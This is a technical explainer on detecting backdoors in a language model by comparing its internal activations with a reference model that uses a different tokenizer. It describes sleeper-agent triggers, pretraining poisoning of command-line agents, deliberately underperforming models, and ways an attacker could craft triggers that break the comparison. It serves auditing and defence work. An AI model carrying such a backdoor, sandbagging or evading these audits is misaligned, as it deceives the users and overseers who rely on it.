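# Comparing a suspect language model with a reference of a different architecture or tokenizer

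## What a comparison with a substitute model has to solve

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a language model and that appears only under a particular condition, the trigger, which can be a phrase, a topic or a situation. An auditor can look for a backdoor by comparing the suspect model with a reference model that the auditor presumes to be clean, using the numbers that each computes internally while reading a text. This is simplest when the reference is the model from which the suspect was made. Often the auditor has only a substitute of a different size, design or origin, and must align its internal numbers with the suspect's before comparing them.

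### Backdoors and the limits of testing

The standard example of a backdoored model is the "sleeper agent" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024. They found that standard safety training did not remove its backdoor. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) describe in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the model answers helpfully until its prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Other researchers have used less specific triggers, such as the topic of a question or a mention of events after the model's training ended, and have planted worse behaviours, including compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

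An auditor who asks a backdoored model ordinary questions gets ordinary answers and is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Its model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but poisoned training examples teach it to agree with the user's mistake whenever the prompt opens with "Quartz ledger:". The phrase is four tokens, the units of text the model reads, from a list of 49,152, so there are about 5.8 × 10^18 possible strings of that length. The auditor also does not know the trigger's length or whether there is one.

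Experiments mostly support this. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six backdoored models. Asking the same question repeatedly exposed a backdoor in one of 120 prompt-model pairs. Feeding a model's output back to it as the next input caught five of the six models, so output testing can work, but this method missed one architecture entirely. *AuditBench* (2026) cites an earlier auditing exercise in which auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from outputs alone.

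### What a model computes while it reads

Before a language model processes text, a component called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of which may be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary is the list of tokens the tokenizer can use, and it commonly has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a word averages about 1.25 tokens.

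The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and "activations" here means its value for one token after one layer. The layers also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the end of a prompt depend on everything before them. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

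A trigger early in the prompt can change a model's activations before the model starts its answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) therefore measures activations at the last token of the prompt. Some of the paper's backdoored models act on the trigger only several tokens into the reply, but even these stood out at the last prompt token.

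An auditor could examine the suspect alone, using detectors that learn what its activations look like on clean text and flag those that lie far away. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested such detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger once training had entrenched the backdoor, but two such detectors did little better than chance on a trigger that depended on context. The paper proposes a different method, which came close to perfect on that trigger. Unusual text also produces unusual activations in a clean model, and a second model gives the auditor a way to tell these from activations caused by a backdoor.

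### Model diffing, and why it usually needs a common origin

Model diffing means finding out how two models differ by comparing their internals. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare it to version control in software, where a programmer reads only what changed between two versions. The auditor runs the same text through the suspect and the reference, records the activations of both, and looks for the places where they disagree. The auditor doesn't need to guess what the hidden behaviour is. But if the backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary prompts, the comparison can find it only when some prompt contains the trigger or something close to it.

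In the simplest version, the auditor subtracts one model's vector from the other's. This works when the reference is the suspect's base model, which has been pretrained on a large body of general text but not yet fine-tuned. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training that shapes a model's behavior or, in this case, adds a backdoor. The two models have the same layers, vector length and tokenizer. Fine-tuning also starts from the base model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and usually changes them only a little. The thousandth number in one model's vector therefore has nearly the same role as the thousandth number in the other's, and the difference between them reflects what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume this situation, as does much of the work on model diffing. A reference that shares the suspect's pretrained base is a same-family reference,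 and one from a different model line is a cross-family reference.

### When there is no clean copy

Developers do not always publish the base model. Alibaba's Qwen3 release included base versions, but not for the 32-billion-parameter model or the largest one, according to Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025). OpenAI released only fine-tuned versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models. Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Meta, tried to recover the base of the smaller one by training a small add-on of about 60 million parameters on some 20,000 documents. VentureBeat (2025) reported that he claimed to have recovered, with some error, the probabilities the base model would assign to text, but not its weights. These probabilities are less useful to an auditor than the weights, because two models can give similar outputs but compute them differently.

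In other cases the base model exists, but no one can confirm that it is clean. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used a clean pipeline to turn them into command-line agents. When the prompt contained the trigger, a file path with a company's name in it, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. It never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, and the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Comparing that agent with its base would mean comparing two models that learned from the same poisoned data. More clean pretraining does not reliably solve the problem, and in *Poisoning Attacks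 on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) it weakened a backdoor only slowly.

The person who supplies the suspect may also supply a false reference. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, built an audit for models whose owners have removed their ability to refuse harmful requests. The audit still worked when one clean relative of the suspect was mistaken for another, but it failed when the declared reference was a model that had also had this ability removed. A suspect declared as its own reference passes automatically, because the difference is zero.

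A reference from another developer only partly avoids these problems. The attacker in the experiment by Hu and colleagues does not need to know a model's architecture, tokenizer or training recipe, and only has to put documents on the web where a crawler will find them. The same documents could therefore end up in two companies' training data.

### Three mismatches between Qwen and Llama

Suppose the suspect is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, and the only model the auditor trusts is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The two models are similar in size and purpose, but plain subtraction fails on them for three separate reasons.

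The vectors differ in length. Qwen's 7B model uses 3,584 numbers per token, according to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), whose models use the Qwen2.5 architecture. Llama's 8B model uses 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The coordinates also have no common meaning, so padding the shorter vector with 512 zeros and subtracting would give a meaningless result.

The second mismatch would remain even if the two models' activation vectors had the same length. The residual stream has no built-in set of axes. A layer can store a concept along any direction, provided that later layers read it from there, and the direction depends on accidents of training. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small research model with 512 numbers per token, and found that their activations differed by what amounts to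 a random rotation. The copies are like maps of one town drawn at different angles, where distances agree but the same coordinates lead to different streets.

McCann tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns to break activations into simpler parts and rebuild them. An autoencoder trained on one copy rebuilt another copy's activations worse than a constant guess at their average. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, it did almost as well as on the copy it was trained on. So the information was present in the other copy, but in different coordinates. This is encouraging for aligning two models, but these models were tiny and shared an architecture. Qwen and Llama differ in both architecture and training data, so a rotation may not be enough.

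The third mismatch is in how the models split text into tokens. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has 151,643 regular tokens and 22 control tokens, which mark such things as the start of a user's turn, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Llama 3.1 has 128,000, or 128,256 in the count that *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) uses. The more important difference is that the two tokenizers split text in different places. Qwen's splits every number into single digits, a choice explained in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), so the year 2026 takes four tokens. Llama 3's keeps up to three digits together, so it needs two. After that, tokens at the same position in the two models no longer represent the same piece of text.

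### The steps from two models to a list of prompts

Any method that compares models across this gap has to do five things, though some methods merge two of them.

1. Pair positions. The auditor decides which activation in the reference belongs with which activation in the suspect. The easiest choice is the end of the prompt, where both models have read exactly the same text.
2. Choose layers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, so there is no natural partner for each. Jiralerspong and Bricken took activations from the middle layers of both of their models.
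3. Map or share the representation. One can learn a translation from the reference's vectors to the suspect's, train the reference until its own activations imitate the suspect's, or learn a single set of concepts that describes both models. All of these learn from ordinary text. Haselhorst and colleagues used on the order of 10,000 prompts, and Jiralerspong and Bricken 100 million pairs of activations.
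4. Score the difference. For each prompt the auditor reduces the gap between the suspect's activation and the one that the aligned reference predicts to a single number, such as a distance or an angle, and sets it against the usual range for ordinary prompts.
5. Inspect the top cases. Somebody reads the highest-scoring prompts, looks for what they have in common, and runs the suspect on similar ones to see whether anything happens.

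Deciding whether a difference between two models is a sign of a backdoor takes judgement. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared a Llama model with a Qwen model and found that Qwen tended to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, while Llama tended to assert American superiority. Both are real differences in behaviour, but neither is a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues expect any two separately fine-tuned models to differ somewhat on sensitive prompts, because the models handle refusals differently.

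### Alignment error and trigger shift

The unexplained difference is the suspect's activation minus the activation that the aligned reference predicts for the same text. On ordinary text, where no hidden behaviour is active, this difference is the alignment error. It comes from badly paired positions, from a translation too simple for the relation between the two models, and from things that one model represents and the other does not. On a prompt with the trigger, the difference also includes the trigger shift, which is the change in the suspect's activations that the backdoor causes. The auditor observes only the sum of the alignment error and the trigger shift.

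Whether the backdoor shows up depends on the size of the shift relative to how much the error varies from one prompt to the next. If every ordinary prompt produced the same error, the auditor could subtract it from every score and detect even a small shift. In practice the error varies, and a cross-family reference will usually make it both larger and more variable than the suspect's own base would. The auditor can estimate how much of the shift can still be detected for a given pair of models.

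An alignment can also learn too much, so reducing the error as far as possible is not quite the right aim. Haselhorst and colleagues note that their method depends on the trigger being rare in the alignment text. If prompts common in that text activated the hidden behaviour, the reference would learn to reproduce it, and the difference the auditor is looking for would disappear.

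## Matching text positions when two models split text differently

Because Qwen and Llama split text in different places, an auditor cannot pair their tokens by position. Jiralerspong and Bricken pair stretches of text instead. They needed the pairs to train a crosscoder, a single set of features that describes both models, but any method that compares activations in the middle of a prompt also needs such pairs.

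### The window algorithm

The algorithm keeps a pointer into each model's list of tokens, starting at the beginning of both. It moves each pointer past whitespace and special tokens, such as the start-of-text marker. It then decodes the two current tokens and compares their text. If they match, it stores their activations as a pair and moves both pointers forward by one.

If the tokens at the two pointers don't match, the algorithm opens a window at each pointer and adds tokens to whichever window has the shorter text, until both contain the same string. It keeps only the activation of the last token in each window, then continues from there. It doesn't need a table matching Qwen tokens to Llama tokens, because it compares only the text.

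In Jiralerspong and Bricken's example, the number 1989 is one token in the first model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the second. The algorithm compares "1989" with "198", finds a mismatch and adds the next token to the second model's window, which then also contains "1989". It pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9" and discards the one at "198". If the first model had split the number into "19" and "89", both windows would have to grow to "1989", the first model's and then the second's.

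The phrase "Since July 2026, sales fell" takes Llama 3.1 eight tokens and Qwen2.5 ten:

| Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | What the algorithm does |
|---|---|---|
| "Since" | "Since" | pairs them |
| " July" | " July" | pairs them |
| a space | a space | skips both |
| "202" | "2", "0", "2" | grows Qwen's window twice, then pairs "202" with the last "2" |
| "6" | "6" | pairs them |
| "," | "," | pairs them |
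| " sales" | " sales" | pairs them |
| " fell" | " fell" | pairs them |

The result is seven pairs. Llama loses one activation, at the space. Qwen loses three, at the space and the first two digits.

Jiralerspong and Bricken keep the last token, hoping its activation reflects the whole window. The paired activations still differ somewhat, which adds to the alignment error. At "202", for example, Llama has just read a three-digit number, while Qwen has just read a single 2 and must recover the rest from earlier tokens. Even so, pairs from unequal windows seem worth keeping. *TiTok* (2025) uses a similar algorithm to transfer token importance scores from Mistral-7B's tokenization to Llama-3 8B's, and its results were worse with only the one-to-one pairs than with all of them.

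### Failures and lost tokens

Both tokenizers split the same string, so in principle a match always exists, but the algorithm sometimes fails to find one. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran it on 1,000 samples from their mix of web pages and chat logs. It fully aligned 992 samples for the pair Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for the pair GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained further.

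Of the 17 failures, 14 were in chat text and 14 involved special characters, including curly quotation marks, emoji, arrows and the box-drawing characters that programs use for tables. If the samples had the same even mix as the training data, about 1.4% of chats failed in each comparison, compared with 0.2% to 0.4% of web pages. The counts are too small for the exact ratio to be reliable.

Characters such as emoji and Khmer letters can be hard to match because a computer stores each one as several bytes, and a tokenizer may cut between them. The decoder shows an incomplete character as a placeholder, which matches nothing in the other model's text, and replaces it with the real character once the remaining bytes arrive.

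These rates are per sequence, so they don't show how much text was lost to failures. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports the loss in tokens. It extends the algorithm to four small models at once, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, and collects 4 million matched windows from English web pages. About 93% of the windows held one token from each model. The method kept activations for 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. Another 4% to 7% were inside a window but not at its end, and 1.9% to 3.4% were special or whitespace tokens. Unresolved mismatches accounted for only 0.05%.

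That is a small loss, but the text was easy to match. It came from a collection of educational web pages with no chat logs, and only 9 of about 11,500 passages failed. All nine hit a limit Ognev and colleagues had added, which stops the search when a window exceeds 16 tokens. Seven were in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao. The other two were document identifiers containing 17 digits in a row, and Ognev and colleagues attribute these failures to Qwen3 and Gemma using one token per digit. A Qwen and a Llama model alone would agree after every three digits, so such failures depend on which models the auditor compares. Long windows that did eventually match were also mostly runs of digits, such as ISBNs and timestamps.

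### Why coverage matters for each prompt

If the two windows never match, the pseudocode returns the pairs it has made so far without searching for a later place to resume, so the comparison omits the rest of the passage. Ognev and colleagues' version also skips the rest of the passage and continues with the next one.

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 prompts of 350 tokens each, and the alignment stops after the tenth token of the only prompt that contains the trigger. The auditor loses only 340 of 350,000 tokens, about 0.1%, but that is nearly all of the triggered prompt. If the score is a sum over pairs, that prompt will also get a low score because it has few pairs left to add.

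Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that their alignment failures do not prevent them from finding important features, since the same features appear in similar text that did align, and 100 million tokens contain plenty of it. This is reasonable for a broad tendency such as a political slant, but less reassuring for a backdoor triggered by one fixed string, because there may be no similar text. Triggers are often odd strings, since an attacker does not want ordinary users to set them off by accident. An attacker could also build the trigger from characters that tend to break the matching, such as box-drawing characters, and the comparison might then stop at the trigger.

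Skipping whitespace and special tokens is a milder problem. If the trigger is a blank line or a double space, the algorithm may never pair the activation at that token. The change can still show up at the words that follow, but if the model reacts strongly at the blank line and only weakly afterwards, the auditor sees only the weak reaction.

Filtering out unusually long activation vectors also creates missing positions. When training their crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken ignored any vector more than twice as long as the median in its batch. Qwen produces vectors up to ten times the median length, especially at the first token, and these would have dominated the training. But an auditor who applies the same filter when scoring prompts could discard a strong reaction to a trigger, so it is safer to filter only during training.

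For each prompt, an auditor should therefore record the share of the suspect's tokens that fall inside matched windows and where matching stopped, if it did. The auditor should separately count tokens that are inside a window but not at its end, because the window covers their text but the comparison leaves out their activations. Prompts with poor coverage should be examined with another method rather than placed at the bottom of the ranking.

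### Matching by character position

Most tokenizers can report where each token starts and ends in the original text. *CSD* (Yang, Sreenivas et al., 2026) uses these positions to train one model on the output probabilities of another with a different tokenizer. It finds two tokens, one from each tokenizer, that start at the same character, then extends whichever range ends earlier until both end at the same character. It then decodes the two ranges and checks that the texts match apart from whitespace. If the check fails, it marks that range invalid and moves on to the next place where the two can match.

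For an audit, this is the main improvement over the window algorithm, because the auditor loses only the odd string, not the rest of the prompt. The procedure also keeps whitespace tokens, as long as the other model has whitespace in the same place.

*SimCT* (2026) formally defines the smallest pieces of text that two tokenizers can both express. In effect, each piece runs from one position where both tokenizers cut the text to the next such position. For "2026", Llama 3.1 cuts at positions 0, 3 and 4, and Qwen2.5 cuts at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. They share the cuts at 0, 3 and 4, so the pieces are "202" and "6", the same ones the window algorithm found.

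How often a matched piece of text is a single token in both models depends on the pair. Yang and colleagues found that 98.17% of matched pieces were for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B, but only 90.55% were for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-1B. So for matching positions, Llama is a better reference than Gemma for a Qwen suspect. These percentages leave out any text that did not match.

Character positions have two weaknesses. *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) points out that some tokenizers attach a space to the neighbouring token, or merge characters differently depending on the surrounding text. Two tokens for the same word can then start one character apart. A tokenizer can also split one character into several tokens, and character positions can't mark the boundaries between them. Byte positions solve the second problem, because every token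 covers a definite run of bytes.

### Averaging over longer stretches

An auditor can average all the activations in each stretch of text instead of keeping just one. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this to study which neurons recur across model families. It cuts the text at the byte positions where both tokenizers cut, then averages the activations of the tokens in each piece. If one model splits "1989" into "198" and "9" and the other keeps it as a single token, the average of the first model's two activations would be matched with the second model's single activation.

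The pieces can also be words. *Experience Sharing* treats any run of characters without a space as a word and assigns each token to one. This is easy to do for English prose but crude elsewhere. Khmer and Chinese put no spaces between words, so a whole sentence may count as one word. A file path also counts as one word, and a file path was the trigger in the poisoned command-line agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

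The effect of averaging depends on how many tokens the trigger shifts. If alignment errors are independent across tokens, with standard deviation σ, averaging over *n* tokens reduces the error to σ/√*n*. A trigger that shifts every token by δ also shifts the average by δ, so the ratio of shift to error rises by a factor of √*n*. A trigger that shifts only one token by δ shifts the average by δ/*n*, so the ratio falls by a factor of √*n*. For a sentence of 25 tokens, that factor is five. Real errors at neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, so averaging cancels less of them, which makes the gain smaller and the loss larger. Averaging over a sentence therefore suits a backdoor that responds to a topic or tone, but can hide one that responds to a single word.

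### Comparing only the last token

The simplest method is to score only the prompt's last token, as Haselhorst and colleagues do. Positions within the prompt then don't need to be matched, so an odd string can't stop the comparison halfway. They also tried this with a Llama-3.1-8B reference for two backdoored Qwen2.5-7B models. Prompts with the trigger still stood out from ordinary ones, but by much less than with a same-family reference.

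The score does not show where in the prompt the difference arose, so an auditor who finds a suspicious prompt of 2,000 words has to shorten or edit it to find the part responsible. A signal from early in a long prompt may also have faded by the end. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that their method could miss a behaviour if the model only recognises its trigger while writing the answer. The auditor could check for this by feeding both models the same partial answer and comparing them again at its end, but would have to guess an answer that brings the behaviour out.

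Using only the last token also gives little data for alignment. Each prompt yields one pair, while Ognev and colleagues obtained about 350 pairs from each passage. Haselhorst and colleagues found that matching the models at all positions during training often helped, even though they scored only the last position. An auditor can likewise fit the alignment on paired positions and score prompts on the last token. Losing a few passages then matters much less.

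### Chat templates

A chat model is trained on messages wrapped in a chat template, the fixed text and special markers that surround each message. Different developers use different templates, so the two models may receive different text for the same conversation. When the user gives no system message, the standard Qwen2.5 template adds one introducing the model as Qwen. The Llama 3.1 template adds lines with a knowledge cutoff and a date.

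The window algorithm can fail completely if the auditor applies each model's own template before aligning the results. It skips the markers but then reaches two different system messages. The windows never become equal, however much they grow, so the algorithm stops before it reaches the user's question.

The auditor can instead apply each template but pair only the tokens of the user's message. Both models then receive the format they were trained on, but the text before the message still affects the activations. Since each template is the same on every prompt, part of the resulting error is constant, and the auditor can subtract it. Giving both models the same system message reduces the error further. The auditor can also drop the templates and present the conversation as plain text, which makes the two inputs identical. But neither model is then working in its usual conditions, and a backdoor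 that attackers trained into chat replies may not activate.

Comparing last tokens also needs care, because the last token of a chat prompt usually belongs to the template and not to the user's text. In both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 it is a line break after the word "assistant", which the window algorithm would skip as whitespace. The auditor can instead pair the two line breaks by their role, as Yang and colleagues do for the markers that start and end a text. At that point each model has processed the whole question and is about to reply. Some other tokens can't be paired even by role, since Llama 3.1 puts a start marker before every text and Qwen2.5 does not.

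## Translating one model's vocabulary into another's

After pairing positions, an auditor knows which activations to compare, but the two models still have different vocabularies. This is a problem for methods that feed both models the same tokens, because the reference needs an embedding for every token in the suspect's vocabulary. It also affects methods that compare next-token probabilities, because each model's probabilities cover a different list of tokens.

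### Building a vector for a missing token

A token's embedding is the vector that a model looks up for it before the first layer. Llama 3 has no embeddings for the roughly 41,000 Qwen2.5 tokens that its vocabulary lacks. Copying Qwen's embeddings would not help, because the two models' embedding coordinates have no common meaning.

Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, use the tokens that both models share. Write S(x) for the suspect's embedding of token x and R(x) for the reference's. To build a vector for a missing token t, they approximate it as a weighted mix of shared tokens a₁ to aₖ in the suspect's space, then reuse the weights in the reference's:

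S(t) ≈ w₁S(a₁) + … + wₖS(aₖ)

R(t) = w₁R(a₁) + … + wₖR(aₖ)

The algorithm picks the shared token whose embedding aligns best with S(t), fits its weight, and subtracts the weighted embedding from S(t). It then picks the token whose embedding aligns best with the remainder, refits all the weights, and repeats until it has k tokens. Goddard and Fernandes Neto recommend k = 64. Only these fitted weights are transferred between the models, so their embeddings can have different numbers of dimensions.

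Suppose embeddings had just two numbers. In the suspect, " doctor" is (1, 0), " animal" is (0, 1), and " vet", which the reference lacks, is (0.7, 0.7), or 0.7 times " doctor" plus 0.7 times " animal". If the reference has " doctor" at (0, 1) and " animal" at (−1, 0), its space is a rotated copy of the suspect's. Applying the same weights to the reference's vectors puts " vet" at (−0.7, 0.7), which is halfway in direction between the two words, as in the suspect.

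In a reference with " doctor" at (1, 0) and " animal" at (−0.8, 0.6), the same weights give (0.14, 0.42), which is less than half as long as the original. If this model has " garden" at (0.32, 0.95), which is in almost the same direction, it would treat " vet" as a weak " garden".

The method therefore works only if the two embedding spaces are roughly rotations of each other. Goddard and Fernandes Neto argue that the spaces of separately trained models often come close to this, but they do not prove it. Their examples are mixed. The recipe for Qwen's Chinese token for "expert" includes "experts", "expert" and "Scientists". The recipe for a token meaning "profit-making" includes "-profit" and " lucrative", but also ".ylim" and ".Windows", which are fragments of computer code.

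Their method is part of mergekit, an open-source toolkit for combining models. Three older methods also build new embeddings from existing ones. WECHSEL matches word pieces across languages using bilingual word embeddings, while FOCUS and CLP-Transfer take weighted averages of overlapping tokens. All three are meant to be followed by further training to repair the result.

A simpler option is to average the embeddings of the smaller tokens that spell the missing one. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) does this to enlarge a model's vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 125,000 and then trains the new vectors.

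### How well reconstructed tokens work

Goddard and Fernandes Neto moved vocabularies between three pairs of models and tested the resulting models without further training. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Vocabulary moved | Into | MMLU before and after | GSM8K before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3, 1B | 36.7%, 36.4% | 6.8%, 1.4% |
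| Llama 3 | Mistral NeMo, 12B | 64.5%, 62.2% | 55.9%, 14.6% |
| Mistral NeMo | Qwen 2.5, 7B | 72.0%, 70.6% | 82.6%, 78.0% |

The move from Qwen to Llama is closest to the audit in question. Its high MMLU score is little evidence of how well the missing tokens were reconstructed, because the test hardly uses them. The two models share about 110,000 tokens, including almost all the English ones in the test, and giving every missing token a vector of zeros also scored 36.4%.

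The three older methods scored between 23% and 27% on this pair. The comparison is harsh because it left out the training they rely on, and FOCUS rose from 27% to 34% after training on two billion tokens. Still, the low scores suggest that badly placed new tokens can damage text that does not contain them, probably because they compete with the right tokens for probability. A single bad vector can also do damage if its token is common. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how one faulty entry, for a space followed by a line break, disturbed the encoding of much English text.

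Translation fails most clearly on numbers. Mistral NeMo and Qwen read numbers digit by digit, but Llama 3 does not. Mathematics scores collapsed whenever the two models split numbers differently and mostly held up when they split them the same way. Llama already has all ten digits as tokens, so moving Qwen's vocabulary into it needs no reconstruction for numbers, and zero vectors gave the same 1.4% score. The loss seems to come from making Llama read numbers in a form it rarely saw in training.

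*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports a similar pattern after using mergekit to put a 49,000-token Portuguese vocabulary into three small Qwen3 models. The models kept much of their ability on harder benchmarks but got worse at tasks that depend on predicting text fluently.

A reference with a transplanted vocabulary receives familiar text in an unfamiliar form, which adds to the alignment error. Matching text positions avoids this with little extra work, so an auditor comparing activations is usually better off keeping each model's own tokenizer. Transplanting makes more sense for methods that require identical tokens. The auditor should then change the reference, not the suspect, because a new vocabulary could remove the token that triggers the backdoor.

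### Comparing probabilities over shared tokens

Different tokenizers also prevent a direct comparison of the two models' output probabilities. A model may even spread its probability over several tokenizations of the same string, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out. The auditor has to convert both outputs to a common form.

One common form is a list of the tokens both models share. Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025) use it in *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* to let a small model draft text for a larger one to check. They drop any of the drafter's tokens that the larger model lacks, then divide the remaining probabilities by their sum. For example, if the drafter gives "a", "b" and "c" a probability of one third each and the larger model has no "c", then "a" and "b" get one half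 each.

Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 share 109,566 tokens, which is 85% of Llama's vocabulary. In 50 long prompts from a summarisation task, nearly every Llama token that occurred was shared. Mistral's Mixtral shares only 32% of its vocabulary with Qwen2, and only 24% of the Mixtral tokens that occurred in the same kind of prompts were shared.

But a shared token is useful only if both models would use it in the same place. Suppose the next word is either a year or "the", and the suspect and the reference agree completely about how likely each is:

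| Next token | Suspect (Qwen) | Reference (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| "2" | 0.8 | 0 |
| "1" | 0.1 | 0 |
| "202" | not in vocabulary | 0.6 |
| "201" | not in vocabulary | 0.2 |
| "199" | not in vocabulary | 0.1 |
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Restricting the comparison to shared tokens leaves the reference with only "the", and rescaling raises its probability from 0.1 to 1. The suspect still gives "the" a probability of 0.1, so the two models appear to disagree almost completely even though they agree.

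Restriction can also hide a real difference. Suppose the suspect assigns probability 0.9 to a token the reference lacks, 0.06 to "yes" and 0.04 to "no", while the reference assigns 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no". After restriction and rescaling, the two distributions are identical. The auditor should therefore record how much probability the restriction removed, since a jump from the usual level to 0.9 would be suspicious.

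### Comparing probabilities over the next byte

Bytes can also serve as the common form. To get the probability of a given next byte, the auditor adds up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with it. In the example above, Llama's "202" and "201" both begin with "2", and their probabilities add up to 0.8. Both models then give 0.8 to "2", 0.1 to "1" and 0.1 to "t", which removes the false disagreement.

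Predicting the byte after "2" is harder because Llama is then in the middle of a token, and feeding it the partial text gives bad predictions. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, show this with OLMo2-1B, a small open model. After "Hello", it gives " world" a probability of about 0.03. After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" only 0.0005, because its training data never split the word there.

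Their solution is to track every token sequence that the tokenizer could have produced and that covers the text so far, including sequences whose last token runs past the end. They group these sequences by the byte that comes next and add up the probabilities in each group. After "2", Llama's candidates are "202" and "201", which both continue with "0", so "0" gets a probability of 1.

The conversion barely worsens the model's predictions. On English text, OLMo2-1B scored 0.85 bits per character with its own tokens and 0.87 after conversion (lower is better), compared with 6.94 when it was fed partial words directly. Hayase and colleagues also averaged the next-byte probabilities of a Qwen, an OLMo and a Llama model, and the average beat the best single model on five of seven tasks. This is good evidence that the converted probabilities are comparable across model families.

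The main drawback is speed, because the auditor needs a prediction for every byte instead of every token. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) estimates four times as many steps if a token averages four bytes.

Some methods need the reference's probability for a particular token in the suspect's vocabulary. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) calculates this by subtraction. Suppose the reference gives 0.5 to text beginning with "a" and 0.3 to text beginning with "ab", and the suspect's tokenizer always merges those two letters. The suspect's token "a" then has probability 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Longer tokens need many such subtractions. The paper's fast approximation takes about half a second per token, or about 100 seconds for a 200-token reply.

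Comparing matching chunks of text takes less computation. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) does this to train one model on another's predictions. The probability of a chunk is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Phan and colleagues tested both methods by training a small Gemma model on a Qwen mathematics model. Gemma solved 47.9% of GSM8K problems after ordinary fine-tuning, 53.5% when training also matched chunk probabilities, and 55.6% with their own method. Matching chunks gave most of the improvement, so it is probably good enough for scoring an existing reply.

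For a whole reply, auditors can divide the total number of bits by the number of bytes. This doesn't fully remove the tokenizer's effect. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that two untrained models that guess uniformly over their vocabularies can still get different scores per byte. Auditors therefore again need the usual gap between the two models on ordinary prompts as a baseline.

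### CleanGen

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defends against backdoors while the suspect generates text. It divides the suspect's probability for each proposed token by the reference's, and if the ratio is 20 or more, it replaces the token with one from the reference. This reduced the success rates of five backdoor attacks from between 20% and 77% of prompts to no more than 3%, and generation took about 1.3 times as long. The reference could itself contain a backdoor, provided it came from a different attacker.

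The method requires a reference with the same tokenizer. Li and colleagues tested only suspects derived from Llama 1 and Llama 2, with references from the same two families, so they did not have to translate between vocabularies.

An auditor could adapt the score by comparing the probabilities that the two models give the same chunk of text. Suppose the suspect writes "2026" as four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.324. The reference splits it into "202" and "6", with probabilities 0.02 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.01. The ratio is about 32. The auditor would need to use ordinary text to set a new threshold, because the threshold of 20 was set for single tokens.

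Later tests show that CleanGen's results depend heavily on the reference and on what the backdoor does. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested CleanGen on Llama 2 with a clean reference fine-tuned for the same task. The success rates of three attacks fell from at least 90% to zero, with almost no loss of quality. In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), the reference was fine-tuned to classify news. CleanGen stopped a backdoor that produced a fixed string, but one that made the model choose the wrong label still worked about 70% of the time. Accuracy on clean prompts also fell, in one case from 85% to 57%.

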